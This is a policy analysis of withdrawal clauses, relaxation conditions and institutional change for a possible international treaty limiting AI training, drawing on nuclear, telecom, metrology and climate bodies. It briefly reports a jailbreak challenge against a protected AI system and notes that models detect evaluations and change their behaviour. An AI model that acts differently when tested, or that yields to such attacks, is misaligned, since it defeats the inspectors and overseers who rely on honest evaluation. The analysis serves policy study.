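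The United States followed the treaty's withdrawal procedure when it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in 2002. The treaty restricted American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. President George W. Bush said it hindered protection against terrorists and "rogue-state missile attacks". The threat he described came mainly from countries outside the treaty. A government might similarly leave an AI treaty because of a data centre in a country that had not joined. Russia thought the American decision was a mistake but had no procedure for contesting it. The day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, a treaty on nuclear missiles.

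Russia could tolerate six months' notice of the US withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty because a missile defence takes years to build. A large training run may take only weeks, so if a country with idle data centres left an AI treaty, the others would have little more than the notice period to respond.

A government that suspends a treaty without agreed conditions for returning may never return. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, alleging American violations, and had not returned when the treaty expired in 2026.

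### How to tell when a limit is no longer needed

None of the treaties in Finke's survey includes a way for members to determine that it has achieved its purpose and can end. They mainly provide for a state that wants to leave early. Omitting an end condition makes sense for a ban on biological weapons, because nobody expects those weapons to become harmless. But most people who propose limits on AI training want to lift them eventually, though Scher and colleagues expect that this could take decades.

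Finke calls a condition that loosens the limits a relaxation condition, and judges candidates by four criteria:

- Accuracy: the condition reflects whether the risk has really fallen, even if companies try to satisfy it artificially or somebody tries to block it.
- Verifiability: everyone can tell when the condition holds.
- Preservation of sovereignty: members keep a plausible way out if their view of the risks changes.
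- Precedent: earlier agreements have used the condition successfully.

The analysis assumes a cap on training computation that the NATO countries and China have signed, with weaker AI powers outside it. The members can't switch off each other's chips, so concern for their reputations is the main thing holding them to the deal. Finke also assumes that they fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s, and that they expect great economic benefits from it. Under these assumptions, accuracy matters most, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent.

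| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI development project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
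| Members specify the condition later | Not applicable | Not applicable | High | Medium |

Only "preparedness" scores high on accuracy. It includes research on making AI safe and society's ability to cope with cyberattacks and unemployment. Members might appoint a council of experts to judge preparedness, but governments could disagree with the council about which risks matter or how much risk to accept.

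A precise test can also mislead. Finke cites an experiment in which people spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful answers, and nobody got it to answer all ten test questions. When the developers opened a similar challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. If a treaty had relied on the first result, its limit would have been raised too soon.

The "medium" rating for the accuracy of an incident-free period seems generous, because a lack of accidents with today's models is weak evidence about larger ones, as Finke acknowledges, and anyone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an incident on purpose. A global project has a different weakness, since if the limit can't rise until a particular country joins, that country can keep it in place by refusing.

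### Finke's recommendation

Finke proposes a five-year agreement that sets up a new organization at the start. The organization would propose conditions for relaxing the agreement's limits, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic changes in society. These conditions would need the members' acceptance. If the members couldn't agree within five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Any member could leave after extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

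The four-month notice period is based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice on the day work began would be free of the agreement when its rival finished. Four months is fairly short by historical standards. Of 86 international agreements in a study that Finke cites, only 28% had shorter notice periods.

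A member that noticed the data centre's construction two months late would remain bound for two months after its rival was ready. This derivation also leaves out the other members, who would want much longer notice, particularly if the country leaving was the leader. One solution is to require a year's notice in general and allow four months or less if inspectors confirm that an outsider is building such a data centre.

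Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider could develop frontier AI, partly because the Washington Naval Treaty was relatively successful. But that treaty had an exit clause. Japan gave notice under it in December 1934, and the treaty ended for everyone two years later.

The recommendation's main weakness is that it handles disagreement among members badly. The agreement ends unless they accept the conditions or extend it, so a government that wants to race can reject every proposal and wait for the agreement to end. Finke suggests letting a subset of members decide if unanimity looks unlikely. This would deal with a small country's objection, but the United States and China would surely both insist on belonging to the subset.

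Developers would also start preparing long before the five years were up. The fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale data centre is a year, so a company that wanted one ready on the expiry date would begin by the end of year four. Suppose preparing costs a tenth of what a country would lose by being unprepared when the limit lapsed. The country should then prepare if it thinks the chance of a lapse is above 10%. Once it has built the data centres, their owners will lobby against renewal, which makes a lapse more likely. A two-year extension would only restart this process.

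Finke recognises that developers could prepare for a fixed expiry date and says that members might need to amend the limits to prevent this. However, the final recommendation does not restrict such preparations.

A safer default would be to keep the limit in force when talks fail. A government that wanted to race would then have to withdraw openly and give notice. If the members agreed to relax the limit, they could raise it gradually, as Finke envisages. If they tripled it no more than once every six months, raising it from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP would take five steps and at least two years, so nobody would gain much by being ready on the first day.

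Members would also have to decide what counts as relaxing the limit. At the historical rate of algorithmic progress, a fixed limit would in practice loosen more than 200-fold over the five years the new organization has for its proposals.

### When departures kill an organization

International organizations usually survive the loss of a member, but it matters who leaves. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that an organization's risk of ceasing to exist is about five times as high after a founding member announces its withdrawal, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 20 times. Departures may also be a symptom of decline. For example, the end of the Cold War caused both the departure of founders from the Warsaw Pact and the pact's later dissolution.

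The most surprising result is that only five of the 51 organizations that lost a member with one of the largest economies died, compared with 136 of all 532 organizations. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas conclude that these departures are associated with survival. But their statistical model puts the risk of death after such a departure at practically zero, which usually means that no organization in the sample happened to die in the following year. The estimate therefore can't show whether such departures help, or how much.

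When the United States announced in 1995 that it would leave the UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO), the organization lost a quarter of its budget, cut staff and reorganized. The reforms persuaded Britain and Germany to stay, and Denmark and Switzerland promised extra money, but the United States didn't return. It did return to UNESCO in 2003, almost twenty years after leaving, and President Bush said the organization had reformed. In about 40% of all withdrawals, the state eventually rejoined.

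The International Bauxite Association was a group of countries that produced aluminium ore. It collapsed some time after Australia, which mined 30% of the world's bauxite, announced its departure in 1991. UNIDO could go on helping poor countries build industries without the United States, but a producers' group needs the main producers. A limit on AI training is more like the bauxite association, because it would protect nobody if the country with the best models left. A scientific panel on AI would be more like UNIDO.

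Evidence on mass departures is less settled. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, an earlier draft by the same two scholars, found that an organization was more likely to die when a larger share of its members left, but the published article found no clear effect.

The draft also contains two good arguments for long notice periods. The United States once announced that it would leave the Universal Postal Union, but stayed after the members agreed to reforms during the notice period. In July 2020 it gave the World Health Organization (WHO) a year's notice, and President Biden cancelled the withdrawal in January 2021, by which time a four-month notice period would already have ended.

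### The American departures since 2025

President Trump began a new US withdrawal from the WHO on his first day back in office in January 2025, and it took effect a year later. He also took the United States out of the Paris Agreement for the second time. The US departure from UNESCO, announced in July 2025, is due to take effect at the end of December 2026. In January 2026 the White House ordered withdrawal from 66 more bodies, including the UN climate convention and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

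The largest of these organizations have kept working, but with less money. The WHO cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth. Its remaining members agreed to pay higher dues, and in May 2025 they adopted an agreement on preparing for pandemics. Countries also reached a climate agreement in Brazil in November 2025 without an official American delegation.

An agreement that survives a withdrawal may still become less effective. Finke notes that only 57 of the 194 parties to the Paris Agreement had submitted new climate plans by September 2025, seven months after they were due. The American withdrawal is unlikely to be the only reason, since many governments had missed earlier deadlines too. It is too soon to say how many of the 66 bodies will last, because some organizations in the historical data took years to close after an important member left.

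The American departures are a warning for AI governance even if all these bodies survive, because they show that one government can leave dozens of organizations at once.

### How an AI agreement might decay

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, describes an agreement that its designers expect to be fragile. Under "Plan A", the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence and delay it until 2040. AI companies make their research public so each government can see what the other's developers are doing. The scenario is a recommendation, not a forecast. Its authors give the plan a 5% to 20% chance of happening in some form, and co-author Daniel Kokotajlo discusses it in an interview, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

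Plan A does not set a single condition for relaxing its limits. The two governments raise a shared ceiling on AI abilities at the same time, then pause in the mid-2030s, when AI systems match the best human experts. They use those systems to work on alignment before going further.

One reason for moving at all is that the deal may not last. In *Introducing Plan A*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, points to the end of New START and the short life of the Iran nuclear deal. He also expects inspectors to miss some chips, and the share might be 1.5%, enough for a secret project to become dangerous after a decade or so. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports that the scenario's authors see about a 48% chance of the agreement collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. If that risk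 were constant, it would be about 6% a year, and the agreement would have a 27% chance of lasting two decades without collapse or serious impairment.

How quickly members relax an agreement should therefore depend on how long they expect it to last. If they trust it to last, they can stop training more capable models and wait for better safety research. But if they expect it to fail, they have a reason to do the riskier work early, while inspectors are still in place. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the authors making this argument against a complete halt, which they think could plausibly collapse within about a decade.

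But using the time this way could make a collapse more dangerous. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson points out that the world's computing power would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. By the scenario's own estimate, each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year without the deal would take about two weeks if the deal broke down in 2033, and less than a day if it broke down in 2040, which is too fast for any notice period to be much use.

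The scenario's remedy is "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would put its new data centres in Mongolia and China would put its own in Canada, so that each country could easily destroy or seize the other's. If the deal ended, both countries would lose the computing power they had built under it. This is a far stricter version of the rule that a departing member must give back what it gained.

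Davidson doubts that governments would carry out the threat. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centres only by accepting the loss of its own. In the scenario, China has more than half as much computing power as the United States in 2040. After the destruction, both would rely on older chips in storage, and China has only a tenth as many of those. This is another case of time inconsistency, because punishing the cheat would weaken China's position in the race, and China might prefer to race with the computing power it had.

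Davidson suggests that reliable AI systems could destroy the data centres without waiting for human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then wipe out much of both economies. Friedman warns that vulnerable data centres might also tempt a government to strike first in a crisis.

The agreement might weaken well before any country formally left. A new president could delay inspections, China could respond by suspending its reports, and both countries could begin preparing for a race while still calling themselves members. Plan A has few rules for this. In the online discussion *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, a defender of the plan calls its governance "relatively structureless" and expects countries to settle disputes case by case. Friedman would start with narrower obligations, reversible concessions, withdrawal periods and outside dispute resolution.

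Davidson proposes instead that members stop building data centres and chip factories at first, and let AI improve slowly through better software. Members could allow more construction later if they needed it, whereas they would be very reluctant to demolish data centres they had already built. The drawback is that a secret project can steal software much more easily than it can hide a new data centre.

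## Technical bodies that have lasted for decades

Four technical bodies have lasted between 69 and 161 years, through wars, departures and complete changes in the technology they deal with. All four have kept their basic purpose and changed almost everything else. Two of them, the International Atomic Energy Agency and the physics laboratory CERN, are among the most popular models for an AI institution.

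| Body | What has stayed fixed | What has changed | Usual way of changing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Telecommunication Union, 1865 | Countries connect their networks under common rules | The technologies covered, and who may use which radio frequencies | A world conference every three or four years |
| Metre convention, 1875 | A common system of units and a shared bureau | The definitions of the units | A vote of the member states, on the advice of specialist committees |
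| CERN, 1954 | Joint, published, non-military research | The machines | A decision by a council of member states |
| International Atomic Energy Agency, 1957 | Checks that civil nuclear material stays out of weapons | What inspectors may see | An extra agreement with each state |

### Four kinds of gradual change

The political scientists James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen, in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (2010), describe four ways in which institutions change without a dramatic break. Members can replace an old rule with a new one. They can keep the old rule and add new ones on top of it. They can neglect a rule while the world changes around it, so that the same words have a different effect, as happens when nobody updates a compute threshold. They can also put an old rule to a new use.

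Mahoney and Thelen expect the kind of change to depend on whether defenders of the old rule can block a new one and on how much room the old rule leaves for interpretation.

| | Little room for interpretation | Much room for interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders can block change | New layers | Neglect |
| Defenders can't block change | Replacement | New uses for old rules |

If the United States and China both had a veto over an AI treaty, the top row would apply. The members could seldom replace a rule, so they would have to add new rules on top of it or let it lose its effect. The theory fits a compute threshold imperfectly, because a number leaves little room for interpretation but still loses its effect as algorithms improve.

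### Telegraphs, radio and the internet

Members of the telegraph union rewrote their founding treaty three times in ten years, then kept the 1875 version for 57 years, according to the treaty collection of the International Telecommunication Union. Telegraph officials still met every few years to revise its attached regulations, so prices and procedures could change while the treaty stayed the same. Governments signed a separate radio treaty in 1906 and merged it with the telegraph treaty in 1932.

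The members then went back to replacing the whole treaty roughly once a decade. In 1989 they agreed on a constitution that was meant to be stable, but too few governments ratified it and it never took effect. A revised version from 1992 did take effect, and later conferences have only amended it.

The ITU constitution ranks above a more detailed convention, and both rank above the Radio Regulations, which set out which services may use which frequencies. Amending the constitution requires approval from two-thirds of the delegations accredited to a conference, and the amendment binds only governments that ratify it. The Radio Regulations are easier to change, and a world conference normally revises them every three or four years. A government that signs a revision without objecting applies it provisionally from the starting date, and after 36 months of silence the ITU treats it as having consented.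 By 2016 the regulations filled five volumes and 2,000 pages, according to ARRL's *Global treaty behind mobile communication celebrates 110th anniversary*.

Frequent revision could make such rules useless to anyone planning a satellite or a television network, which may operate for decades. Conferences can reduce the problem by announcing changes early. In 2012, for example, governments decided to let mobile phones use a television band in Europe, Africa and the Middle East, but the change took effect only after the next conference, in 2015. Kydland and Prescott recommended a delay of this kind for new economic rules.

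ITU members also have little reason to cheat, because a broadcaster that moves to a frequency somebody else is using will probably suffer interference itself. By contrast, an AI developer that breaks a training limit alone gets ahead of its rivals. The ITU also lets governments keep their "entire freedom" over military radio, where they would be least willing to give way, although they should avoid causing interference as far as possible. A similar exemption would bring more countries into an AI treaty, but it would leave out some of the most dangerous systems.

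The union has been much less successful with its other regulations, on international telecommunications traffic, which have the same legal rank as the radio rules. In 2012 some governments wanted to add provisions that touched on the internet. Eighty-nine countries signed the new version and 55 declined, including the United States. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reports that members were still divided over whether to reopen the negotiations before the union's November 2026 conference in Doha. Every government needs some agreement on radio frequencies, even one it dislikes, but many preferred to have no international rule on the internet, and an easier procedure could not change that preference.

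Even separating a constitution from its details can be difficult. From 2011 to 2013, a working group sorted every clause of the union's constitution and convention into fundamental provisions and provisions that members could change without ratification. According to the group's report, ITU (2014), some members thought certain rules on financial contributions were merely procedural, while others wanted to keep them in the constitution, where governments would have to ratify any change. The group also noticed that its plan could make some agreements between states subordinate to a document that was not a treaty. The union still has both its constitution and its convention. Drafters of an AI treaty would probably find the sorting easier at the start, before governments know which clauses favour them.

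The union's broad purpose has made it easy to find new uses for it. At Doha its members adopted their first resolution on lunar exploration, according to Arete News' *ITU expands global digital agenda from AI to lunar communications* (2026).

### A new kilogram that weighs the same

Seventeen states signed the Metre Convention in 1875 and set up a shared laboratory outside Paris, the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM). Its scientists have since helped replace their own standards. The metre was once defined as the length of a metal bar, but since 1983 it has been defined by the speed of light.

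The kilogram took longer. From 1889 it was defined as the mass of one platinum-alloy cylinder in the bureau's vault, so if the cylinder lost a few atoms, the official mass of everything else increased. When BIPM retired the cylinder, it explained that scientists could check its stability only by comparing it with identical copies, which was difficult and potentially inaccurate. Over about a century, the masses of the cylinder and its copies diverged by around 50 micrograms (millionths of a gram).

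The new definition uses the Planck constant, h, a number in quantum physics that links energy to frequency. One instrument that connects it to mass is the Kibble balance, which weighs an object against the force on a coil of wire in a magnetic field. In simplified form:

m = k × h × f₁ × f₂ / (g × v)

Here m is the object's mass, g is the local strength of gravity, and v is the speed at which the coil moves in a second stage of the experiment. The frequencies f₁ and f₂ come from the quantum devices that measure the electrical power, and k is a known number that depends on how those devices are set up.

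Before 2019, scientists put a mass they knew from the cylinder into this equation and solved for h, but now h has a fixed value and they solve for m. Existing measurements stayed valid because the fixed value came from experiments that had used the old kilogram. On the day of the change, the cylinder still weighed one kilogram to within one part in 100 million, or 10 micrograms, according to the resolution of the General Conference on Weights and Measures (CGPM, 2018). Mass standards used in industry had uncertainties of about 80 micrograms per kilogram, so their users did not need to recalibrate them.

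The bureau's advisory committee on mass, the CCM, had published conditions for the change long before anyone could meet them. Its *Recommendation 1* (2005) called for the best experiment to be accurate to two parts in 100 million, with no significant unresolved discrepancies between independent results. A 2013 list required at least three independent experiments accurate to five parts in 100 million, one of them accurate to two parts in 100 million. It also required scientists to compare their mass standards with the old cylinder and test the procedures for using the new definition.

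By 2017 laboratories had reached the required accuracy, but their most precise results still failed a standard statistical test of consistency. CCM (2017) acknowledged this and recommended going ahead anyway. Publishing the conditions in advance therefore didn't remove the need for judgement, but it let outsiders see where the committee had used judgement.

The committee also added a safeguard. Laboratories that can now produce their own kilogram base their certificates on an agreed value instead of their own results. The committee recalculates this value after each round of comparisons and normally limits any change to 5 micrograms. According to *Report on the Calculation of the CCM Consensus Value for the Kilogram* (Stock and Davidson, 2026), the new average in the latest round would have moved the value by 7.9 micrograms, so the committee moved it by only 5. The old cylinder now officially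 weighs 12 micrograms less than a kilogram, which is still within the stated uncertainty of 20 micrograms.

An AI institution could use a similar method to change how it measures a limit. To replace a compute threshold with a test of dangerous abilities, it could apply both to the same models for two years, then set the pass mark so that nearly all the models under the compute threshold stayed legal. Developers would have less reason to suspect the institution of using a technical change to make a political one, and members could tighten the limit later in a separate vote. But keeping those models legal would be the wrong aim if models below the compute threshold had already proved dangerous.

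The pace of the kilogram's redefinition would not suit AI either. Fourteen years passed between the first conditions for the change and the new definition. If algorithms kept improving at their historical rate, the computation needed for a given level of ability would fall by a factor of almost five million in that time.

Metrologists, the scientists who study measurement, are being just as patient about redefining the second. The best optical clocks are up to 100 times more accurate than the present definition allows, but scientists disagree about which atoms to use, and some of the criteria for a new definition are still unmet. BIPM's *Projets de résolution* (2026), the draft resolutions for the 2026 conference, therefore calls for a proposal in 2030.

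Another draft shows that waiting can also make users lose trust in an institution. Timekeepers occasionally add a leap second to official time to keep it close to the Earth's rotation. In 2022 the member states decided to change this system by 2035, but timekeepers may soon need to remove a second, which nobody has done before. Experts put the chance of this happening by 2035 at 30%, and preparing for it could cost industry about as much as the millennium bug did. The bureau cannot force anyone to use its time, so it has to keep that time useful. The draft proposes making official time continuous from May 2027, partly because some users might otherwise switch to the time broadcast by navigation satellites.

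### Nuclear inspections after Iraq

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has had harder work, because some of the governments it inspects may want to deceive it. Until 1991 its inspectors in practice checked only the nuclear material and sites that a government had declared. Iraq passed these inspections while it ran a secret weapons programme, partly in other buildings at the research complex the inspectors were visiting. Inspectors uncovered the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War and the UN Security Council gave them much wider powers.

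Two-thirds of the agency's members must ratify any amendment to its founding statute. One from 1999, which would enlarge the agency's board from 35 countries to 43, still isn't in force. The board found two easier ways to strengthen inspections. It first decided that existing agreements already allowed some new methods, such as wiping surfaces at declared sites to look for traces of nuclear material. For wider access, it approved a model Additional Protocol in 1997, which each state could add to its existing agreement.

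According to an IAEA leaflet, the protocol lets inspectors visit any building on a nuclear site with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' in some cases. They also receive information on everything from uranium mines to nuclear waste, and can take environmental samples elsewhere. States join voluntarily, but the protocol binds them once it is in force.

According to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*, 137 of the 188 states without nuclear weapons had both the standard agreement and the protocol at the end of 2024, 47 had only the standard agreement, and four had neither. The five recognised nuclear powers and India also have protocols, so 143 states have one in total.

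Optional rules let willing states go ahead, but the governments that others most want to inspect can refuse them. Iran signed the IAEA's Additional Protocol in 2003 and has applied it twice, most recently under the nuclear deal, but has never ratified it.

The IAEA can put some pressure on governments that keep outdated terms. In 2005 its board decided that a simplified arrangement for states with little nuclear material was a weakness, and approved a new version. Fifteen states still had the old one at the end of 2024. The agency no longer draws conclusions about whether those states are complying, so they can't use its approval to reassure their neighbours. An AI inspectorate could refuse to certify a country that kept an obsolete training limit.

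Pressure of this kind has not worked in Iran. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran has not let inspectors back into them since. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the agency inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power plant in the quarter before November 2026. Iran has not told the agency what happened to its highly enriched uranium, some of it close to weapons grade.

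The agency also doesn't know exactly where one of Iran's enrichment plants is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran declared the plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that morning. Rafael Grossi, who heads the agency, told the Security Council in October that Iran was legally obliged to grant access, as reported in Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). By then a second war, which began in February 2026, had damaged more nuclear facilities.

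The agency's rules are still in force, but other governments can't use them to find out where the uranium is. Two members of the agency bombed sites that its inspectors had been visiting, and the attacks may also make it harder to persuade other countries to accept inspections. A government that gave an AI inspectorate a list of its data centres would have to consider whether an enemy could use the list to choose targets.

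### A laboratory that outlives its machines

CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, is the obvious precedent for a joint AI laboratory. Twelve countries founded it near Geneva in 1954. Their convention named two specific accelerators, machines that speed up particles so that physicists can study their collisions. By the 1960s physicists wanted a much larger one, and the members had to revise the text. Since 1971 the convention has referred to "one or more" accelerators in each laboratory. The members kept the ban on military work and the duty to publish results.

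With this more general wording, CERN's council could approve later machines without a new treaty, but the bargaining was still hard. In 1968 Britain refused to help pay for the larger accelerator, which was planned for a separate site elsewhere in Europe. It joined after the project's leader suggested building the accelerator more cheaply beside the existing laboratory, where an older machine could supply it with particles. In 1994 Britain and Germany held up approval of the Large Hadron Collider until the host countries, France and Switzerland, agreed to contribute more.

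Reusing old facilities has probably helped CERN survive as much as its founding convention has. An accelerator from 1959 is still part of the chain that feeds the Large Hadron Collider, which occupies a 27-kilometre tunnel dug for its predecessor. Building each new machine elsewhere would have meant giving up equipment that still worked. A joint AI laboratory could keep its buildings, power supply and staff, but it would have less to reuse because its chips would be out of date within a few years.

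CERN also requires little trust among its members. They publish what they learn and remain free to do physics at home, so a country that leaves loses a share in the work but faces no new danger. Spain left in 1969 and rejoined in 1983. A joint AI laboratory might require its members to stop training frontier models at home, and it could not safely publish everything it made. A departing member could then be a serious threat or be defenceless itself. Political conflict can end cooperation even in open research. In 2024, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, CERN let its cooperation agreement with Russia expire.

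### How much four survivors can prove

All four bodies combine a fairly stable purpose with some easier way of changing the details. This does not show that the combination is why they lasted, because bodies that failed may have had it too. If three-quarters of all international organizations had such a procedure and it made no difference to survival, four survivors picked at random would still all have one 32% of the time (0.75⁴).

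These four bodies are also not a random sample, since they are famous partly because they lasted. People who want an AI institution call for "a CERN for AI" rather than another Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics, the computing body that closed in 1988.

Comparing successes and failures within one organization removes some of this bias, because the staff and members are largely the same. The telecommunication union regularly revises its radio rules but has made no progress on its telecommunications regulations since 2012. The atomic energy agency persuaded 143 states to accept a new protocol but has not been able to enlarge its board. The union's two sets of regulations have the same formal procedure, so the procedure can't explain the difference, which probably depends on whether the members want a common answer.

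This suggests that AI institutions will find it easiest to revise rules that every major member needs, such as a shared format for reporting incidents or a common way of counting FLOP, and much harder to revise limits that some members don't want. An easy amendment procedure would still be useful for such limits, because it would let members act quickly during the short periods when they agree.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

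Nuclear inspectors have a great advantage that AI inspectors would lack, because the quantity they look for doesn't change. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb. If that quantity fell threefold every year, as the computation needed for a given level of AI has, it would be about 8 kilograms after one year and less than 1 kilogram after three. Inspectors would have to search for smaller amounts each year, and stocks they had judged too small for a bomb would become large enough.

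Uranium is also hard to copy or hide. A country that wants twice as much must mine and enrich twice as much, and the work leaves particles that inspectors may find years later. The weights of a trillion-parameter model, at two bytes per parameter, take up two terabytes and fit on a pocket-sized drive. Inspectors who lose track of a uranium stock, as they have in Iran, can at least hope to find it again and account for every kilogram, but if they lost track of a model for an hour, they could never be sure that nobody had copied it.

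Civil and military uses are also easier to separate for nuclear technology than for AI. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to 3–5%, while weapons generally use about 90%. A general-purpose AI model has no equivalent gap, since the same model may help one user design a medicine and another design a poison.

Inspectors could test the model, but the results might not be reliable. Rost notes that recent models detect when someone is evaluating them and change their behaviour, and that full access to their weights and training records doesn't solve the problem. Metrologists spent years on disagreements of a few parts in 100 million, but they didn't have to consider whether a kilogram would change in response to being weighed.

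The nuclear comparison works better for the hardware. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, whereas many countries have uranium in the ground. Large data centres also use enough electricity to be hard to hide. An inspectorate that counted chips and monitored big data centres could therefore borrow much from nuclear practice, including seals, cameras and short-notice visits. It would become less useful as dangerous training runs needed fewer chips.

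The most awkward difference between nuclear and AI inspections is who would face the strictest ones. Nuclear inspections are strictest for countries that have promised not to build weapons. The protocols of the five recognised nuclear powers and India differ greatly from the standard one, according to NTI's *IAEA Additional Protocol* (2021), and the American version lets the government exclude sites for national security reasons. This is tolerable in a system meant mainly to stop more countries from getting the bomb. An agreement to limit frontier AI would need its most intrusive inspections in the United States and China, and neither has ever accepted such IAEA inspections of its nuclear weapons programme.

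## Expert panels: from climate change to AI

Governments that would never admit foreign inspectors to their laboratories are often willing to let scientists summarise published research for them. An expert panel that does this enforces nothing, so it can change its conclusions without parliamentary ratification. But the panel is only useful if people believe its conclusions, and they may think it unreliable if it changes them often or biased if it never does.

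The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has faced this problem since 1988, when the UN Environment Programme and the World Meteorological Organization founded it. Its members are 195 governments, and it does no research of its own.

### How the climate panel revises its conclusions

The IPCC works in cycles. Each one produces three main reports, on climate science, on impacts and adaptation, and on cutting emissions, followed by a synthesis. Cycles have typically lasted five to seven years, according to The Wire Science, though the sixth took longer.

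Governments and accredited organizations nominate scientists, and a bureau elected by the governments chooses the authors. In August 2025, it chose more than 600 from over 3,700 nominees for the current cycle, the seventh. Outside experts review the first draft, and both experts and governments review the second. The authors must respond to every comment. The 2021 report on climate science drew more than 78,000 comments.

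Government delegates then meet the authors and go through the summary for policymakers line by line. Every delegation present has to accept each sentence, but the authors can refuse wording that the full report doesn't support. Governments accept the full report as a whole, without editing it.

The table shows how two of the panel's central conclusions have changed.

| Report | Have people caused recent warming? | Estimated warming if carbon dioxide doubles |
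|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Too early to tell | 1.5 to 4.5°C |
| 1995 | A "discernible" human influence | 1.5 to 4.5°C |
| 2001 | Likely caused most of it (at least 66%) | 1.5 to 4.5°C |
| 2007 | Very likely (at least 90%) | 2 to 4.5°C |
| 2013 | Extremely likely (at least 95%) | 1.5 to 4.5°C |
| 2021 | Unequivocal that people have warmed the climate | 2.5 to 4°C |

The last column is better evidence of honesty than the middle one, because in 2013 the panel lowered the bottom of the range again in response to new studies, even though this was welcome news for opponents of emission cuts. Readers can follow the changes because the panel gives words such as "likely" a fixed numerical meaning. If an AI panel without such definitions called a danger "serious" one year and "significant" the next, nobody could tell whether its view had changed.

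Line-by-line approval makes bold sentences hard to keep. If each of 195 governments had an independent 1% chance of refusing a sentence outright, the sentence would have a 14% chance of surviving (0.99¹⁹⁵). In practice governments object in groups and usually settle for softer wording, which is why far more text survives than this calculation suggests. Still, in 2014 they cut figures showing emissions by country income group from the summary on reducing emissions, though the figures stayed in the full report.

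In return, a government that has accepted every sentence of a summary can't easily dismiss it at the next climate negotiation.

### The Himalayan glaciers

The IPCC's 2007 report on impacts stated that the Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if the Earth kept warming at the current rate. Many of these glaciers are far too thick to melt that quickly. The date came from a report by the environmental group WWF, which had relied on a 1999 magazine article. A 1996 study had predicted that glaciers outside the polar regions would shrink greatly by 2350, so 2035 may be a miscopying of 2350.

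Reviewers, including the Japanese government, had questioned the passage before publication, but the authors left the date in. Because the claim was in a chapter on Asia and not in the summary, governments never went through it line by line. An Indian study found less alarming changes, but the panel's chairman at first dismissed it as "voodoo science". The IPCC expressed regret for the error in January 2010, almost three years after governments had accepted the report.

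In March 2010 the chairman and the UN Secretary-General asked the InterAcademy Council, an organization of national science academies, to review how the IPCC worked. The reviewers reported in August. They thought the process had been successful overall, but they found that some authors had expressed high confidence in statements that were too vague to disprove or had little evidence behind them. Their recommendations included:

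- a rigorous policy on conflicts of interest
- stronger powers for the editors who check that authors have dealt with reviewers' comments
- clearer labelling of sources that had not been through peer review
- an executive committee, with some members from outside the panel, to act between the meetings of governments
- a limit of one cycle for the panel's leaders.

By the middle of 2012 the member governments had adopted most of this in some form, along with a procedure for correcting errors. They set up the executive committee but filled it with the IPCC's own officers. The reforms took only about two years because the governments could change the panel's procedures at an ordinary meeting. The 1999 amendment to enlarge the IAEA's board, by comparison, still lacks the ratifications it needs to take effect.

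The reforms probably helped the IPCC keep its standing, but its openness mattered too. It had published the reviewers' comments and the authors' replies, so outsiders could find out where the checks had failed.

### A fight over dates

Governments are deadlocked over when the IPCC should finish its next three main reports. Many countries want them ready by late 2028, when a summit will conclude the next "global stocktake", the Paris Agreement's periodic review of governments' collective progress. Others, including China, India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia, want a longer schedule so that developing countries have more time to review the drafts, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC frustrating and disappointing meeting leaves AR7 timeline in deadlock*.

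In Addis Ababa in October 2026, governments failed for the sixth meeting in a row to agree on a timetable for the IPCC's reports (Carbon Brief, *Q&A*, 2026). *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists the four options still open. The fastest would publish the reports in May, July and September 2028, and the slowest would finish in July 2029. The technical phase of the stocktake ends in June 2028, so only the first report would be ready for it under any of the four. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether the other two will come out before the political decisions at the end of 2028.

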